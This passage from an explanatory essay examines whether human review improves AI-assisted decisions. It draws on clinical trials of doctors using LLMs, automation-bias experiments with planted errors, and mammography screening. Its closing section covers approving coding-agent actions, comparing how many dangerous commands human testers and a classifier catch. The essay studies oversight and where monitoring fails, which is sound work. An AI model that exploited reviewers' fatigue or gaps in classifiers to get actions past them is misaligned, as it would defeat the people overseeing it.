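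Gaube and colleagues doubt that real-time oversight will be feasible for some systems in which many agents interact, and suggest limiting beforehand what such systems can do. The hospital could apply the same idea to its drafts. If its trial showed that nurses rarely notice a missing warning about fainting, it could have the software add the warning to every reply about blood-pressure drugs, or send messages about those drugs to a nurse without a draft.

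## Whether human review improves decisions

The hospital can plant errors in drafts to find out how many its nurses catch. That alone won't show whether patients are better off because a nurse reviews the drafts. A nurse can also spoil a good draft, and nurses might give better advice if they never saw a draft. To find out, the hospital would have to compare the nurse alone, the software alone, and both together.

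### Three ways to score the same decisions

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 doctors in dermatology 16 multiple-choice questions each. After answering each question, the doctor saw the answer from CORA, an LLM system that searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports and cites what it finds. The doctor could then change their answer. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, and only one doctor did worse.

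The paper's counts also let readers work out how CORA would have done without the doctors. CORA was right in 473 of the 521 cases that doctors first got right, and in 171 of the 215 that they first got wrong.

| Who decides | Right answers out of 736 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors alone | 521 | 70.8% |
| CORA alone | 644 | 87.5% |
| Doctors after seeing CORA's answer | 608 | 82.6% |
| An ideal reviewer, who picks the right answer whenever the doctor or CORA has it | 692 | 94.0% |

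CORA made doctors more accurate, but accepting all its answers unread would have produced 36 more correct answers than letting the doctors decide.

Beating the person alone is therefore a fairly weak result, because anyone can do it by copying a better machine some of the time, without using any judgement. If the pair does better than either the person or the machine alone, each must have contributed something the other lacked. The table shows that the doctors had something to add, since an ideal reviewer would have beaten CORA by 48 answers. The doctors fell short of that ideal in 84 cases. In 61 they kept a wrong answer although CORA had the right one, and in 23 they gave up a right answer of their own.

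The weaker result can still be useful, because where the law or the hospital's own policy requires a person to decide, the software can't be used alone. The relevant comparison is then between a person with the software and one without it. Exam questions also make the software look better than it would in practice, since someone has already gathered the facts and written them down.

### What 106 experiments found

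*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment measured the performance of humans alone, AI alone and the two together. The paper reports results as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely scores vary. By convention, 0.2 is a small difference and 0.5 is a medium one.

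| Person and AI together, compared with | Average effect (g) |
|---|---|
| The person alone | +0.64 |
| The better of the two | −0.23 |
| The better of the two, in decision tasks | −0.27 |
| The better of the two, in creation tasks | +0.19 (not significantly different from zero) |
| The better of the two, when that was the person | +0.46 |
| The better of the two, when that was the AI | −0.54 |

On average, AI helped people, but the combination did worse than the better of the two alone. People chose among fixed options in decision tasks and produced something open-ended, such as a text or picture, in creation tasks. The gain in creation tasks is based on only 34 results and could be due to chance, although the difference between the two kinds of task is statistically significant.

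The last two rows are the most useful for a hospital. In one set of experiments, people judged whether hotel reviews were fake. People working alone were right 55% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and the two together 69%. With photographs of birds, people alone scored 81%, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. The person made the final decision in nearly all the experiments, so the result depended on knowing when to overrule the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to do so.

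In the same results, people improved by 0.74 over working alone when the AI was the stronger partner, which is more than they gained when they were the stronger partner. They did worse only in comparison with the AI working alone. Wilson and colleagues therefore go too far when they infer from these results that better models may lead to poorer outcomes. As models improve, decisions may well get better while the reason for letting a person overrule the models gets weaker.

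Earlier experiments had similar results. In *Disparate Interactions* (2019), Ben Green and Yiling Chen asked online workers to predict whether criminal defendants would miss their court date or be arrested again before trial, and showed some of them an algorithm's risk score. Even with the score, people predicted less accurately than the algorithm alone, and they couldn't tell how accurate either they or the algorithm were. They also used the score unevenly, in a way that raised their estimates for Black defendants and lowered them for white ones. The participants weren't judges, who might do better, but the experiment suggests that people assigned to catch an algorithm's unfairness can also add to it.

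It is unclear how far these studies apply to an LLM that drafts replies. About 85% of Vaccaro and colleagues' results come from choices between fixed options, usually with a suggestion from the AI. An LLM writes out its reasons and answers follow-up questions, which could help a reviewer find a mistake or make the mistake more persuasive. Models now outperform people at many more tasks than in 2023, so more work falls into the group where people and AI together did worse than AI alone. The individual results also varied greatly, so the average poorly predicts how any one system will do.

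The nurse's work involves both kinds of task. He has to find kind, clear words for the dizzy patient, which is creation and probably easier with a draft, and he has to decide whether she must see someone today. He does both while reading the same draft, and he may write a better reply but make a worse decision than he would have without it.

### Trials with doctors and language models

In most trials that gave doctors an LLM, the model alone scored highest, followed by doctors with it and then doctors without it. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 doctors worked through written cases. Those with an LLM scored 76% and those without it 74%, a difference that could easily be chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it. According to *AI Consilium*, doctors in a later trial on managing patients' care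 scored better with GPT-4 but took longer.

The doctors in 2024 may not have known how to use a chatbot. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, tested a version of GPT-4 instructed to compare its diagnoses with the doctor's, point out disagreements and criticise both. Seventy US doctors worked on the same cases as in 2024. Some saw the AI's opinion before forming their own, and others answered first.

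| Arrangement | Average score |
|---|---|
| Doctors without AI | 75% |
| Doctors who answered first, then saw the AI's opinion | 82% |
| Doctors who saw the AI's opinion first | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

Doctors did better with the AI than without it, whether they saw its opinion first or second, but they did not do better than the AI alone in either case. The three-point difference between the two orders may be chance, since the trial was only large enough to detect a difference of about ten points. Doctors who saw the AI's opinion first scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts that matter most to a patient.

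Everett and colleagues credit the gains to the design of the system. That's plausible, but the comparison with 2024 isn't randomised, and 32% of the earlier doctors had never used generative AI, compared with 8% of the doctors in this study. The score without AI also came from the doctors' first answers, before they saw the AI's, so a second look at the case might have improved some answers even without AI.

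The result doesn't fit well with the advice that the nurse should record how urgent a message is before he opens the draft. If the AI is usually right, a doctor who relies on it early will usually benefit. Thinking first should help when the AI is wrong, but this trial used the AI's ordinary output, so it can't establish whether that's true.

The order affected the AI as well. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list contained all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses 3% of the time when the AI went first, and 48% of the time when it had already received them, even though it had been instructed to set the doctor's answer aside. A nurse who types "probably nothing serious, but what do you think?" may therefore get an answer that repeats his own opinion. The hospital could avoid this by having the software assess the message without his view, and hiding the result until he has written his own.

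Pooling the studies doesn't yet give a clear answer. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, found ten peer-reviewed studies that met their criteria. In the two that gave combined scores for diagnosis and management, doctors gained 4.9 points on average with an LLM, but a new study would be expected to find anything from a loss of 32 points to a gain of 41. They found no overall time saving. Medical notes written with an LLM were better in some respects, but about 26% to 36% contained factual errors.

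### When the advice is wrong

Review is supposed to protect patients from bad advice, so the most relevant trials are those that give doctors bad advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial from the summer of 2025 in which 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases. All of them had taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations or ignore them. For half the doctors, the researchers had put errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

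Doctors given error-free advice scored 84.9%, and those given the flawed set scored 73.3%. Their first-choice diagnoses were right in 90.5% and 76.1% of cases, respectively. Since half of the advice in the flawed set was still sound, the errors probably lowered performance in the other half by more than these averages suggest.

Every group received advice, so the trial shows how the effects of bad advice differ from those of good advice, but not from those of no advice. The AI was also wrong half the time, far more often than one the doctors would normally use. It's hard to say which way this biases the result. Frequent errors do more damage in total, but they also give people a reason to stay alert, which the nurse's rare dangerous drafts don't.

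Experience makes reviewers less likely to be misled by wrong suggestions, but even very experienced reviewers can be misled. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms beside suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The experiment did not use an LLM. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust, and then 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists gave correct ratings 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% of the time when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

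In the dermatology study, the doctors also judged whether CORA's citations supported its answer, and their behaviour depended heavily on that judgement.

| Situation | What the doctor should do | No citation seemed to support CORA | At least one did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor wrong at first, CORA right | Switch | 34% did (17 of 50) | 77% did (93 of 121) |
| Doctor right at first, CORA wrong | Keep the answer | 92% did (23 of 25) | 35% did (8 of 23) |

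Citations were a useful signal overall. CORA was right on 93% of the questions where most of the doctors found a supporting source, and on 66% of the others. But when a source seemed to support a wrong answer, most doctors who had been right switched to the wrong answer. The numbers in the bottom row are small. The citations also weren't randomly assigned, so a doctor who already half believed CORA may have read its sources more generously.

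Even an accurate citation could mislead the nurse. If the draft cites the drug's official leaflet to show that dizziness is common in the first weeks, he has no more reason than before to look for the patient's second drug.

Explanations haven't reliably helped either. Vaccaro and colleagues found that neither an explanation nor a confidence level made a significant difference on average. *AI Consilium* mentions a trial in which biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and showing them pictures of what the AI had relied on didn't undo the harm.

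Warning doctors about particular cases worked better. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial in which 72 doctors trained in AI could consult advice from ChatGPT-5.1 on six cases. The advice again contained serious errors in three of them. Half of the doctors were also shown ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and, for each case, a numerical rating of the advice and a traffic light, based on the average judgement of three LLMs from different families. These doctors scored 7.6 points higher than the other half (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

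We can't tell from the trial which part of the package worked. I expect most of the benefit came from the traffic light, since a doctor can't tell from a general accuracy figure which case to worry about.

The design also has a weakness. The researchers planted the errors, so the three rating models hadn't made them and could detect them. A mistake that all three models shared would get a green light, and doctors might then trust it as readily as they trusted a wrong answer with a citation.

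Doctors may copy AI output less in ordinary practice than in experiments. In the PreA trial, Tao and colleagues found no detectable difference between the notes of doctors who received the chatbot's reports and those of doctors who didn't.

### The part the model plays

The model can answer before or after the doctor, but there are other ways to divide the work. In *Who Does What?*, Chappidi, Singh and Krauze (2026) reviewed 113 papers on decisions made with LLMs and identified 17 recurring patterns of roles for the person and the model. They applied different patterns to real diagnostic cases and compared the accuracy, agreement and complexity of the model's outputs. The choice of pattern could change the outputs and therefore the decision.

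At the hospital, the same model could write the reply, look for gaps in the nurse's reply, or settle a disagreement between two nurses. A model that scores well in one role may not score well in another, so the hospital should test it in the role it will have. Chappidi and colleagues also draw attention to who keeps control of the decision, whether the model appears as a superior or an assistant, and whether the process makes the person think before accepting an answer. They compared what models produce, so their work doesn't show which pattern leads nurses to the best decisions.

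### The Swedish mammography trial

The most encouraging result comes from a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening, which used image-analysis software rather than an LLM. Normally two radiologists read every mammogram. In the trial, the software scored each examination's risk from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The radiologists could see the scores, and the software also marked suspicious areas on the riskier images.

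*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results of a randomized trial of nearly 106,000 women.

| Outcome | Radiologists with AI | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
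| Cancers that came to light between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

The difference in cancers diagnosed between screenings could be due to chance, but the trial was designed only to show that AI support was not much worse on this measure, and it did. An earlier analysis found that radiologists had 44% less reading to do, according to ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers*.

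Much of the software's work here was selecting which images needed a second reader. A radiologist still looked at every image, so a woman whose score was wrongly low missed only the second reading. In the experiments with written cases, by contrast, the AI gave a complete answer and the doctor had to decide whether to believe it. The radiology software also had one narrow task, and the researchers could check its results against the cancers that appeared over the next two years.

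The trial is consistent with Vaccaro and colleagues' findings, because it compared people who had AI with people who didn't, and AI usually helps in that comparison. No group of women had their mammograms read by the software alone, so the trial can't show what the radiologists added to the software's reading. It also can't separate the benefit of sorting the images from the benefit of marking them.

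In another design, the human and the AI assess each case separately. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes a study called ScreenTrustCAD, in which two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result. If the AI's score was high enough, the case went to a joint discussion even when both radiologists had passed it. This design outperformed ordinary double reading. It prevents the radiologists from relying on the AI in their first reading, but both of them still have to read every mammogram.

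The hospital could borrow from both designs by having software score incoming messages for risk and send the riskiest to two nurses, one of whom answers without a draft. It would first need evidence that the scores are accurate, for instance by comparing them with emergency visits in the following days. A message about dizziness is harder to score than a mammogram because the patient may not mention an important detail.

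### Approving what an agent does

Software developers have more experience reviewing agents than hospitals do. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked users for approval before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that the constant requests led to approval fatigue. Auto mode replaces most of these requests with a classifier, a program that blocks commands it classifies as dangerous. Anthropic made auto mode the default on several plans in August 2026.

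Users had been approving 97% of the requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. This is weak evidence of careless review, since most of the commands were probably safe and a careful reviewer would have approved them too. A test with commands known to be dangerous is more informative. In one such test, reported by the website Hyrax, human testers caught 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), while the classifier blocked 937 (89%). The testers' rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% once they had answered 50 or more requests, while the classifier's rate stayed the same.

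Anthropic was testing its own product and had a commercial reason to get rid of the requests, but the gap is very large. As a rough estimate, adding human review to the classifier would have stopped about 16 of the 116 commands it missed, if the testers were as likely to catch those as any others. They would have had to read every request to do so.

People seem to review larger units of work more critically. Claude Code users reject 39% of plans and 3% of single requests. Hyrax concludes that developers read plans carefully and click through the rest. But users may also reject more plans because plans, unlike most commands, involve choices about which people have preferences.

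Users also change how they supervise as they gain experience. In an Anthropic study from early 2026, summarised on the website jc-aiwiki, new users let the agent act without asking in about 20% of sessions, and the most experienced users did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. In Baum and Laux's terms, they had changed from a gate to a switch. The more frequent interruptions suggest that experienced users were still watching, but don't show whether they stopped the right actions.

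Each approval also covers more work than it used to. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in November 2026 that the best public models could complete software tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours, or more than three working days, succeeding about half the time. The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) explains that METR's measure refers to how long a person would need, not how long the model runs. The reviewer may therefore receive several days' work long before a colleague could have finished it, with an even chance that it's wrong. Checking it line by line could use up much of the time the agent saved.

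When a program can test the result, the reviewer helps most by making sure the test covers what matters. When no program can, reviewers have to choose what to read. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer who runs three or four sessions at once and checks on them when he needs to. But when the agent reviews other people's code on his behalf, he goes back to checking each review himself before it goes out.

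The hospital would face the same choice if its system began to act as an agent. A nurse who has approved two hundred record searches in a shift probably won't notice if the next request cancels the wrong patient's blood test. He would do better to review the agent's plan at the start and then a short list of proposed changes to appointments and prescriptions, while the software blocks everything outside the plan. The hospital could run a trial with planted errors and compare how many the nurse and a second program each stop.
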